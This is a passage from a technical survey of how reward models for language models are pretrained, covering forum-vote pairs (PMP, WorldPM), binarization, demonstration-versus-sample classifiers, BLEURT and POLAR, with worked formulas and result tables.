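| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | Same collection | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 400,000 | Same collection | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

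With 8,000 comparisons, ordinary training did worse on HHH-Alignment than leaving the network frozen, as the theory predicts. But the evidence for distortion is weak, because the two did equally well on a third test, MT-Bench. With 40,000 comparisons, ordinary training did better on every test, which fits the washing-out argument.

The last column fits it less well. On pairs from the same collection, the advantage of the extra loss over ordinary training shrank from 2.9 points to 1.1 as the data grew. On HHH-Alignment it barely shrank, from 6.8 points to 6.4. More comparisons largely made up for the missing loss on the test that resembled the training data, but not on HHH-Alignment. Part of the gain might come from extra practice on preferred responses, but with 400,000 comparisons, predicting general pretraining text instead worked almost as well (79.2%), which suggests that preserving the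 original features accounted for much of the gain.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, reached a similar result with 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on labels from much smaller models. They penalized hidden states for moving away from those of the starting checkpoint. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods, across both familiar and new preference datasets. However, one Qwen reward model trained this way still scored 2.6 points below the smaller model that labeled its training data when both were tested on a new dataset.

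Both teams started from assistant checkpoints. Their results are a reason to care about the starting features, but they don't show that the raw pretrained model's features are better.

### Whether later training narrows the features

The argument for starting from the raw pretrained model is that SFT and the stages after it may already have discarded features that a reward model needs. SFT is itself fine-tuning on a limited set of responses. But SFT keeps the trained next-token layer, so it should produce less of the mismatch between a new head and old features that causes the distortion described above.

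Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured something close to narrowing. They collected a model's last hidden states for many texts and calculated the effective rank of those states, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Variance spread evenly over four directions gives 4, while a split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% gives about 1.2.

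Both SFT and DPO increased the effective rank, so by this measure SFT broadens the states, although the models became less robust on data unlike their training data. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem, compressed the states and made the model's responses less diverse.

Compression could hurt a reward model if it removes the directions with less variance. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on science questions fell from 97% to 16%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy stayed at 97%. But they did not train reward models, and training for verifiable rewards may also add features that help with judging mathematics. This argument for starting from the raw pretrained model is plausible when the alternative is a heavily trained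 reasoning model, but weak when it is an ordinary SFT checkpoint.

### One reward model for several policies

A company often builds several assistants from one pretrained model. A reward model that starts from one of them may favour that assistant's habits over those of the others. The raw model has none of these habits, although it can still pass on preferences from pretraining. Starting from the raw model would have suited Llama 3, because annotators compared responses from pairs of models that Meta had often trained on different data.

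Sharing a reward model also takes less compute, and it made InstructGPT's policies of different sizes easier to compare. But the same scores may not work equally well for training every policy. A policy learns from differences between the scores of its own responses, so it learns slowly from a reward model that rates them all about the same, even if the model is accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports training several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against a set of public reward models. The reward model that produced the largest real improvement differed between policies.

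## Starting from a model trained on public votes and edits

Neither pretraining nor SFT shows a model better and worse responses side by side, so it has to learn to tell them apart from human comparisons, which are expensive. But millions of people have already made similar judgments for free by voting on answers and comments or undoing bad edits. Preference model pretraining (PMP) trains the model on those judgments first, then on the paid comparisons.

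### How votes and edits become pairs

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed PMP in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and tried it on models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It has three stages:

1. Pretrain the model on general text (400 billion tokens in their case).
2. Train it on millions of pairs taken from public websites.
3. Train it on human comparisons, of which there may be only a few thousand.

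The pairs for the second stage came from three sites. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, the team gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. The team then sampled pairs of answers to the same question whose scores differed. For example, unaccepted answers with 3 and 4 upvotes both score 2, so they can't form a pair, but unaccepted answers with 3 and 7 upvotes can, because they score 2 and 3. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

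The team built 1.1 million pairs from Reddit. Each pair consisted of two comment threads that were identical except for the last comment, and the team treated the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. It used only subreddits it considered high-quality, such as AskHistorians and explainlikeimfive. It left out AmItheAsshole, where users judge one another's behaviour, because that subreddit overlapped with one of the team's tests of moral judgment.

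Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits rather than votes. When an editor reverts a change as suspected vandalism, the restored section counts as the better text and the vandalized section as the worse. The two versions often share most of their words.

The three sources together contain 8.3 million pairs, about 70% of them from Stack Exchange. The second stage uses a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, and the third uses a hundredth. Anthropic kept the three stages and both ratios in 2022, when it trained reward models for an early chat assistant on well over 100,000 human comparisons.

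The second stage is far longer than ordinary reward-model training. The team's preferred format doubles the number of pairs to 16.6 million, which takes about 32,000 updates in batches of 512. Huang and colleagues' reproduction of OpenAI's work used about 1,450. Each update also uses ten times the learning rate of the final stage. Training on this scale can change the network's features considerably, so how the pairs enter the loss matters more than in a short run.

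### Labeling each text as good or bad

The obvious way to use a pair in which answer A beat answer B is to apply the Bradley-Terry loss directly, so that A scores higher than B. Askell and colleagues got better results by splitting it into two new pairs, a step they call binarization:

- "GOOD:A" should score higher than "BAD:A".
- "BAD:B" should score higher than "GOOD:B".

Each answer appears twice in the binarized data, once with the right label in front and once with the wrong one, and the model learns to give the right label the higher score. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs from the final task, models first trained on binarized data were about 5 percentage points more accurate than models first trained on the ranked pairs. After 5,000 pairs, the advantage was about 2 points. These are averages over several tasks, and the results varied a good deal between tasks.

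Some of the authors were surprised, because a reward model is meant to rank responses and binarization removes the ranking. They suggest that a ranking learned from forum votes is rigid, and that the model has to unlearn parts of it when the final task ranks texts differently.

Training on the ranked pair pushes r(A) − r(B) towards a particular value. The loss on the binarized pairs depends only on r(GOOD:A) − r(BAD:A) and the corresponding difference for B. The model still has to learn how likely readers are to favour an answer like A, but the loss doesn't determine how A's score compares with B's, so the human comparisons can set that order later.

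### When an earlier ranking does harm

Askell and colleagues tested the explanation with an artificial task that let them control how much two rankings disagreed. They put the 676 two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ in a random order. Each text repeated one combination several times, and the better text in a pair was the one whose combination came earlier in the order. The final task was to learn this order from comparisons.

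Four models trained on scrambled versions of the order before the final task, made with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps of two symbols. A fifth model first trained on a binarized version, which labeled the first half of the list good and the second half bad. A sixth trained only on the final task.

We can estimate how much of the true order survives each level of scrambling. A single swap leaves a given symbol in place with probability 1 − 2/676, so all 640 swaps leave it in place with probability about 15%. Two symbols that have never moved are still in the right order. If one has moved to a random place, the order is right two times in three, and if both have moved, it is right half the time.

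| Random swaps | Symbols that never moved | Pairs still in the true order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 98% |
| 40 | 89% | 93% |
| 160 | 62% | 77% |
| 640 | 15% | 55% |

The more scrambled the first order was, the less efficiently the model learned the true one. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, it learned less efficiently than the model that had skipped the first stage. Even the most scrambled order agrees with the true one on slightly more than half of all pairs, so training first on an order that is right more often than chance can still be worse than skipping that stage.

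The binarized version worked about as well as the order with 40 swaps, although it contains much less information. It doesn't rank symbols within the same half of the list, which leaves about half of all pairs unordered. Guessing the order of those pairs would get 75% of all pairs right, compared with 93% for the order with 40 swaps. Learning a missing preference seems to be easier than correcting a wrong one.

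The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for real text. Its symbols have no general reason to rank in any particular order, so the model can only memorize the order. Votes on real answers can also teach the model to recognize relevance or completeness, which stays useful when the final ranking differs from the forum's. The best public dataset would closely resemble the human comparisons, but developers rarely have one that does, so Askell and colleagues recommend binarization as a compromise.

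### Keeping text prediction in the loss

Binarization was not enough by itself. The second stage worked well only when the model also kept learning to predict text. The loss that Askell and colleagues settled on is

L = λ L_preference + μ L_text

where L_preference is the Bradley-Terry loss, L_text is the ordinary next-token loss on the better text of each pair, and both weights are 1. They compared four versions of the second stage on Reddit data, then fine-tuned each model on summary comparisons and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a story.

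| Second stage | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| Preference loss only | Better with very few pairs, then worse than the baseline |
| Text prediction only | About the same as the baseline |
| Both | Consistently better than the baseline |

They suspect that with the preference loss alone, the model learns shortcuts such as length and word frequency, which help predict Reddit votes but are of little use elsewhere. If so, adding text prediction would force the model to keep richer features. Text prediction alone made almost no difference, so the benefit can't come simply from training on more good text.

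This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that keeping a text-prediction loss during the final reward training helped most on an unfamiliar test set. The loss should be needed more in PMP, because that stage is longer and has a higher learning rate.

Reading the score at a special end token also helped in both the second and third stages. Without that token, the model has to score a text with no sign of whether more will follow, and a few more words can reverse the meaning. For example, adding "except on Windows" to "This always works" changes the answer.

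### WorldPM and the choice of forum

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), mainly at Alibaba's Qwen team, returned to forum votes in *WorldPM* with larger models and more data. They wanted to know whether training on votes, like next-token prediction, keeps improving results as models and data grow.

The first experiment compared forums by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table shows the resulting models' accuracy, in percent, without further training on human comparisons. The PPE benchmark has two parts, one based on users' choices on a chatbot comparison site and the other on answers whose correctness can be checked. The labels in RMB come mainly from GPT-4. ArmoRM, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, is included for reference.

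| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Quora | Reddit | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human choices | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 75.4 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 59.5 | 72.3 |

The model trained on Stack Exchange beat those trained on the other two forums on every benchmark, and it beat ArmoRM on two of the five. The model trained on Reddit votes was only slightly better than guessing at predicting which response chatbot users would choose. Training on the mathematics forum alone worked almost as well as training on all of Stack Exchange, even for general conversation. The paper concludes that preferences carry over between subjects. A likely reason is that good answers in mathematics share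 qualities with good answers elsewhere, such as being correct and addressing the question.

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected as many usable pairs of replies as they could from Stack Exchange, about 15 million. They scored each reply by its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Most posts have only one reply and many replies have no votes, which made much of the site unusable. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and trained for one epoch. Wang and colleagues say they follow the binary approach of the original PMP work, but the loss they describe compares the two replies directly.

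### What more votes improve

Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on twelve test sets as training went on, and found three patterns.

The first group of tests uses responses written to deceive a judge, for example by inserting a factual error or by answering a slightly different question well. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more training data at every model size. The paper takes this as a sign that reward models often score polished but wrong answers too highly because they were trained on too few comparisons.

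On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, the benefit depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, including a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. Apparently, a model can learn from votes to prefer correct answers only if it can already tell which answers are correct. Askell and colleagues found a similar pattern with small fine-tuning sets, where PMP helped mainly models above about a billion parameters.

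Tests of people's or GPT-4's overall preferences showed no such improvement. The loss soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a difference between the style these judges like and the style the model learns to favor from votes. They think better annotation would help more here than more forum data.

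The models kept their ability to recognize harmful content, but late in training they got worse at handling requests that only sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

In the largest run, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped after about 12.6 million pairs, just as its gradients spiked. The researchers believe the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. That is possible, but they saw the drop in only one run, and a sudden change in the loss doesn't show what the model learned.

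They also fine-tuned versions of the 72-billion-parameter model saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. Starting from the 5-million-pair version was already substantially better than starting without vote training. With more pairs, accuracy on checkable answers rose most consistently, while the other measures fluctuated.

### What a vote measures

The main objection to this approach is that votes are not careful judgments of quality. Answers that more people see attract more votes, and early answers have longer to collect them. Tastes in humour, length and tone also differ between forums.

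For example, suppose that 1,000 people see an answer posted in the first hour and 1% of them upvote it, giving it 10 votes. A better answer arrives the next day. Only 200 people see it, but 3% of them upvote it, so it gets 6. *WorldPM* would label the first answer as the preferred one. Anthropic's rounded logarithm gives both answers a score of 3, so the pair is discarded instead of mislabeled. But if 2,000 people had seen the first answer, its 20 votes would give it a score of 4, and Anthropic's method would mislabel the pair too. A stricter rule would keep only pairs in which the later answer has more votes, but it would discard a lot of data.

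Wang and colleagues first suspected that forum votes were very noisy, and they tried hard to clean them. One of their worries was that a difference of one or two votes means little, so they trained separate models on pairs with differences of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes. All four models had between 62.3% and 63.1% accuracy on human choices. The model trained on the narrowest margin had the lowest accuracy on RewardBench (79.9%, against 84.2% to 85.5% for the others) but the highest on RM-Bench, so close votes are still useful for training. But we can learn little from this test about the effects of popularity or timing, which can produce wide margins as easily as narrow ones.

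They also filtered the data with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model, removing every pair in which it scored the less popular answer higher. On Quora data, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4%. On Stack Exchange data, RewardBench accuracy rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%, and RMB accuracy fell slightly. They attribute the difference to Stack Exchange's stricter moderation.

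Wang and colleagues then trained models on the removed Stack Exchange pairs. Those models scored 16% to 20% on RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned a consistent preference opposite to the benchmark's. Wang and colleagues conclude that these votes are genuine human preferences rather than noise, and that filtering replaces people's preferences with the reward model's.

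This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the result would look the same whether the removed votes were random, biased or sincere. Even if the votes had been coin flips, the filter would have put every pair that contradicted the reward model into the removed set, and a model trained on that set would have learned the opposite of the reward model's preferences. A model trained on all the Stack Exchange votes, without filtering, reached 84.4%, which is better evidence that the votes mean something.

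A model trained on votes sometimes also learns a better standard than hired or volunteer judges apply. In one of the paper's examples, a user of the chatbot comparison site asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. It doesn't, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The user preferred a response with an invalid proof of the claim to one with a counterexample. The vote-trained model scored the invalid proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76. This example was chosen to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

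The effect of each forum's taste is harder to dismiss, because training on votes from Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange produced such different models. Later training on human comparisons may remove some of the difference. Askell and colleagues combined two summary-scoring models, one first trained on Reddit votes and the other on Stack Exchange votes, and gained only about half a percentage point in accuracy. If the two models had made very different errors, combining them should have helped more. But the test covered only summaries like those in the training data, where the human comparisons had the most influence.

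### Ratings, user feedback and web text

A reward model can also be trained on numerical ratings, instead of votes, before human comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA first trained a Llama 3.1 70B assistant model to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings of individual responses, then trained it on comparisons between responses from the same dataset. The resulting reward model scored 94.1% on RewardBench. Because both stages cover the same responses, the first ranking should rarely contradict the second, which is the situation that worked best in the scrambled-symbols experiment. However, people have to be paid for the ratings as well, so this approach doesn't solve the shortage of labels.

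A reward model can also be trained on the reactions of people talking to a chatbot. They asked the question themselves, so unlike most forum voters, they know what they needed. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on such conversations, without annotated preference pairs, and reports that they outperform some conventional reward models with 70 billion parameters.

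In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) train reward models without human feedback by splitting web documents into a beginning and a continuation. The real continuation counts as the better response, and continuations of other documents in the same batch count as worse ones. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text steadily improved accuracy on both versions of RewardBench for starting models of several families and sizes.

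It isn't obvious why this should work, since a continuation taken from another document is usually wrong because it is about something else. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, analyse the problem for models that score descriptions of images. If a model trains on real pairs of a context x and a text y, and on rejected texts drawn from a distribution q, the ideal score is, up to scale and a constant,

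log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ]

where p is the distribution of the real texts. When the rejected texts are simply descriptions of other images, q(y | x) is just p(y), the overall frequency of the text. The score then measures how strongly the text is associated with the image. Suppose accurate descriptions are nine times as common as inaccurate ones, both for this image and in general. Accuracy then multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount and cancels out. The model learns to recognize the right topic but gets no reason to prefer a true description to a false one.

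Their experiments support this. They kept a vision-language model frozen and trained only a linear reward head. When the rejected texts were descriptions of other images, the head separated 99% of its training pairs but did worse on a reward benchmark than the untrained model. It did much better when the rejected text was the original description with a small change, such as a red fence becoming a blue one. With 15,000 pairs, this method scored 3 to 4 points higher than training on a curated preference dataset. However, training the whole network on the curated pairs raised the accuracy they produced by 11 points, so the advantage may not carry over to ordinary reward-model training.

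Fan and colleagues may have avoided the worst of the problem by using only mathematical text. The rejected continuations are also about mathematics, so the model can't rely on the broad topic and has to depend more on whether the continuation follows from the preceding text.

The choice of pairs can matter even when benchmark scores don't show it. Li and colleagues divided their altered descriptions into two groups by whether a separate image-matching model could detect the change, and trained a head on each. The two heads had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging whether a description mentioned things that weren't in the image.

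The Wikipedia pairs in the original PMP data come closest to these small alterations. A vandal who changes a date leaves the topic and most of the wording intact, so a model can identify the worse version only by noticing the false date. Many vandals instead insert insults or nonsense, which are much easier to spot. Selecting the subtler edits might teach a reward model more about accuracy than adding more votes would, but neither Anthropic nor the Qwen team tested this.

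## Starting from a model trained to tell demonstrations from model samples

Forum votes and reverted edits exist only where people have already reacted to a text, but developers can use demonstrations to make pairs for almost any prompt. They sample a response to the demonstration's prompt from a language model and label the demonstration as better. Such a pair, called a demonstration contrast, needs no human judgment, and developers who have run SFT already have the demonstrations. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* mentions this option in a footnote, for cases where expert examples exist but nobody has collected worse ones.

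The label records only whether a text is a demonstration or a model sample, so a model trained on these pairs learns to recognize the source. It learns about quality only to the extent that the two sources differ in quality.

### What such training learns

Write P(y) for the probability that the demonstrator answers a given prompt with y, and Q(y) for the probability that the model does. Now mix equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, and train a classifier to predict which is which. Out of all the copies of y in the mixture, the share that the demonstrator wrote is

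D(y) = P(y) / [P(y) + Q(y)]

The classifier's loss is lowest when its output D equals this share. The odds in favour of the demonstrator, D / (1 − D), are then P/Q, and the log-odds are log(P/Q).

The Bradley-Terry loss leads to the same score, which also came up in the work on image descriptions. Suppose a pair contains texts a and b, one from each source. Either the demonstrator wrote a and the model wrote b, which has probability P(a)Q(b), or it was the other way round, with probability P(b)Q(a). The chance that a is the demonstration is therefore

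P(a)Q(b) / [P(a)Q(b) + P(b)Q(a)] = σ( log[P(a)/Q(a)] − log[P(b)/Q(b)] )

The reward model predicts σ(r(a) − r(b)), so its best score is log(P/Q) plus a constant for each prompt.

To see what this score rewards, suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and the model 60% of the time. The model also opens half its answers with "Certainly!", which people do only 2% of the time, and this opening is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

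| Response | P | Q | P/Q | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain opening | 0.882 | 0.30 | 2.94 | 1.08 |
| Wrong, plain opening | 0.098 | 0.20 | 0.49 | −0.71 |
| Correct, "Certainly!" | 0.018 | 0.30 | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| Wrong, "Certainly!" | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

A correct answer scores 1.8 higher than a wrong one with the same opening, but a plain opening adds 3.9. A wrong answer with a plain opening therefore scores 2.1 higher than a correct one that starts with "Certainly!" The score measures how closely an answer resembles the demonstrations, and it weights each feature by how well that feature separates demonstrations from model samples, regardless of how much people care about it.

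The signal also fades as the policy approaches the demonstrations. If SFT brings the model to 85% correct answers and 3% "Certainly!", a classifier trained on fresh samples gives a correct answer an advantage of only 0.46. If the model matches the demonstrator exactly, P equals Q and every response scores zero, even though one answer in ten is still wrong.

Keeping the old classifier instead can make the policy exaggerate the differences between demonstrations and its own samples. For the penalized objective that Stiennon and colleagues used, the best policy is proportional to Q(y) exp(r(y)/β), where Q is the policy before training. If the reward r is log(P/Q), where P is the distribution of demonstrations, this becomes Q × (P/Q)^(1/β). With β = 1 the result is P, so the policy reproduces the demonstrations. With β = 0.05, the value in their work, the ratio is raised to the 20th power. If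 60% of demonstrations and 50% of the model's samples contain a bulleted list, the best policy writes a list 99.97% of the time.

### Length as a tell

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal observed this kind of overshoot in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). They used GPT-5.1 responses as demonstrations, some written for adults and some for children. For each audience, they trained a simple classifier to tell the demonstrations from a policy's samples. Each classifier used only eight features of a response, covering its length, its mix of topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. These features are interpretable, so the researchers could see what the classifier rewarded.

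The reward favored longer responses. For adults, the two terms that depend only on length give a 1,480-token response about 2.4 more in log-odds than a 574-token one. When the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy against the fixed classifiers, its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the classifiers nearly always scored the policy's responses as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. Retraining the classifiers on fresh samples during the run kept the average near 648 tokens and produced a much better policy. That policy won 85.8% of decided comparisons against the original Qwen model, compared with 58.1% for the policy trained on fixed classifiers and 79.0% for SFT alone.

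The same work shows that a classifier's ability to recognize demonstrations is a poor guide to its ability to pick the best of several samples. One pair of classifiers scored a random GPT-5.1 response above a random gpt-oss-20b response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When they chose among 16 gpt-oss-20b responses to the same prompt, their choice beat a random alternative only 58.2% of the time, excluding ties. All 16 came from the same model, so the features that distinguish its responses from GPT-5.1's may have varied little among them. Wiliński and colleagues also noticed that the 16 responses were often very similar, which would limit how much any judge could improve on a random choice.

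A language model used as a classifier has access to far more than eight features, so it has more ways to identify a text's source, and nobody can list them all. Later training on human comparisons can correct the weights it gives those features, but as with the scrambled symbols, unlearning a wrong preference may take more comparisons than learning a missing one.

### Which texts to contrast

One way to reduce tells is to choose the two sources so that they share them. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, took demonstrations from GPT-4 and trained much smaller policies, GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. A classifier can easily tell GPT-4 from GPT-2 by its choice of verbs or its formatting. They compared three sets of training pairs:

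- The demonstration against a sample from the initial model. The two differ in quality, but also in everything else that distinguishes GPT-4 from a small model.
- The demonstration against a sample from the model after SFT. The quality gap is now smaller, so the remaining tells count for more.
- A sample from the model after SFT against a sample from the same model before SFT. Both come from one network, so they share many habits, and what differs is mostly what the demonstrations taught.

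The last kind worked best when the resulting reward models were used to pick the best of several responses from the SFT model. It contains no demonstrations, although the demonstrations determine how SFT changes the model. Its ideal score is the log of the ratio of the SFT model's probability for a response to the initial model's. Both probabilities can be computed directly from the models, so in principle one could compute the score without training a classifier.

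Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, contrast each demonstration with a sample from the current policy. Their method is designed to alternate between updating the reward model and updating the policy, so that the samples stay current. In practice they found one round sufficient, training the reward model on the whole dataset before updating the policy. A second version has no separate reward model and scores a response by the ratio of the policy's probability to a reference model's. For this version they resampled during training, which generally gave slightly better results than a single set of samples.

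Neither work goes on to train its reward model on human comparisons, so both test the classifier as a finished reward model and leave open how good a starting checkpoint it would make. Human preferences did shape the data in one experiment by Li and colleagues. The researchers used the preferred responses from Anthropic's public comparisons as demonstrations, and selected the best 10,000 with an existing reward model that was itself trained on human preferences.

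### Anthropic's early tests

Askell and colleagues tested training a model to tell demonstrations from model samples as an intermediate stage before training on human comparisons. They started from their pairs of Reddit comments, all written by people. They fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter model to imitate the more popular comments, then replaced the less popular comment in each pair with a sample from that model. The number of pairs stayed the same, so the two datasets differed only in where the worse text came from.

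After further training on each final task, the model first trained on human-versus-model pairs did much better on HellaSwag and somewhat better on summary comparisons. On the five ethics datasets, neither kind of pair gave consistently better results.

The team suggested that this pattern reflects the model's ability to detect machine text. All the wrong answers in HellaSwag are model-written, so a model that has learned to detect machine text has almost learned the task. Many of the summaries are model-written too, but detection can't show which of two model-written summaries is better, which may be why the gain was smaller. The advantage disappeared on the ethics datasets, which contain no model-written text. The tests therefore don't show that learning to tell demonstrations from model samples taught the model much about quality.

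Still, most comparisons for reward models today are between two model samples, as in the summary data. A training stage that teaches a network to detect typical machine errors, such as repetition or incoherence, could help with these comparisons even if detecting the source of a text does not. The summary result is consistent with this, but it is one small gain on one dataset.

The team also trained classifiers to judge each token separately. A third of the training texts were entirely human, a third came entirely from a 13-billion-parameter language model, and a third began as human text that the model then continued. The classifiers started from pretrained models and could spot low-quality machine text. To test them as judges, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question in several language benchmarks and ranked the answers by the classifier's score for how human they were. On LAMBADA,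 which asks for the last word of a passage, this ranking was much worse than ranking by the language model's own probabilities.

The formula for the ideal classifier explains the failure. Suppose a passage ends with "door" 60% of the time in human text and with "gate" 2% of the time, while the model gives them 50% and 0.5%. The ratios are 1.2 for "door" and 4 for "gate". The classifier therefore prefers "gate", which the model underrates, although a person would write "door" thirty times as often. To recover the human probability, one has to multiply the ratio by the model's probability:

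P = Q × D / (1 − D)

Askell and colleagues found that ranking the answers by this product could improve on the language model alone. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of β = 1 does the same multiplication, because it starts from Q and reweights it. Best-of-N sampling does so only partly. Likely answers appear more often among the N samples, but the choice among those samples depends only on the ratio.

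### Artificial errors with graded labels

A developer can also create the worse text by damaging a good one. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) did this before reward models for chat assistants existed. BLEURT scores a sentence, such as a machine translation, by how well it matches a reference sentence. It starts from BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, and is trained first on synthetic pairs and then on a few thousand human ratings.

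For that stage, the researchers made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. They masked some words and had BERT fill the gaps, translated sentences into another language and back, or deleted words at random. The model then learned to predict several automatic measurements of each pair, including word overlap, similarity of meaning, and whether one sentence implied or contradicted the other. It also learned to predict whether back-translation had produced the altered version. This is a source label, but it was only one of nine targets.

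When a model is trained to tell demonstrations from model samples, the labels "human" and "model" don't indicate how bad a text is. Training it to separate paraphrases from contradictions addresses this weakness fairly directly. The same procedure can produce both, so the network has to use the meaning of the sentences to separate them.

The extra stage improved the larger model's rank agreement with people, measured on a scale where 100 is perfect. Agreement rose from 59.8 to 62.5 on translation ratings from 2017, with 5,360 human ratings for training, and from 34.5 to 35.6 on ratings from 2018, with 9,492 for training. The smaller gain in 2018 doesn't show that the additional human ratings had made the synthetic stage redundant, because the 2018 test ratings were also noisier. Sellam and colleagues found the stage most important when the ratings were scarce or came from a different kind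 of text.

BLEURT's measurements depend on having a reference, which a chat reward model usually lacks. The largest recent project in this line of work also uses a reference.

### POLAR: telling any two policies apart

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, calls its method POLAR, for policy discriminative learning. Its pretraining uses neither demonstrations nor any notion of a better text. For each prompt, one policy writes two responses, A₁ and A₂, and a different policy writes a third, B₁. The reward model reads the prompt with two responses at a time, and the loss is

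loss = −log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁) )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with an additional input, the reference A₁. The model learns to give a higher score to the response from the same policy as A₁, though the policy behind B₁ may well be stronger.

The argument for this objective begins with the best policy under a KL penalty:

π*(y) = π_init(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_init is the policy before training and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

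r(y) = β log[ π*(y) / π_init(y) ] + β log Z

Every reward function corresponds to a target policy, and the reward is, up to a constant, the log-ratio between that target and the initial policy. The average of this log-ratio over the target's responses is the KL divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are the same. The researchers conclude that a reward model measures how far one policy is from another, and that it can learn to do this for arbitrary policies before anyone decides which target is desirable.

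The last step is more of an analogy than a derivation, since the formula concerns one known target and the pretraining data contains none. We can work out what the model does learn from the loss in the same way as before. Given the reference, the ideal score is the log of the ratio between the probability that the reference's author would write the candidate and the probability that another policy in the pool would. Suppose there are just two policies, one that writes bulleted lists 90% of the time and one that writes them 10% of the time. If the reference contains a list, the first policy wrote it with probability 90%. A second response from the same author then contains a list with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a response from the other policy contains one with probability 0.18. The ideal score is therefore log(0.82/0.18), or 1.5, for a candidate with a list and −1.5 for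 one without.

This score would be close to the ratio in the formula if the reference made its author obvious and the policy in training wrote like the rest of the pool. But a single response seldom identifies its author so clearly, so in practice the model has to estimate whether two texts are similar in the ways that texts by one author usually are. The comparison involves a demonstration only when someone supplies one as the reference.

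### Data, human rankings and scaling

The pool contained 184 policies: 53 pretrained models, 53 chat models, and 78 checkpoints saved during the training of one more pretrained model. They generated 3.6 trillion tokens, almost all of them continuations of passages from ordinary pretraining text, and only about 1% came from chat models. When policies got stuck in loops, the team cut the repetitions short but left signs of them, since a tendency to loop helps identify a policy. POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters started from pretrained InternLM2.5 models, so policy discrimination was an intermediate stage for them, as vote training was for Anthropic's models.

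The next stage uses human judgments. Annotators ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response became the reference, and the loss trained the model to score the second-best above the worst:

loss = −log σ( r(x, best, second) − r(x, best, worst) )

For most prompts, two of the responses came from public preference datasets and the third came from a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. This stage teaches the model which kinds of resemblance to the reference matter to people. The 1.8-billion-parameter model averaged 74.0% on the paper's preference tests with this stage and 66.3% without it.

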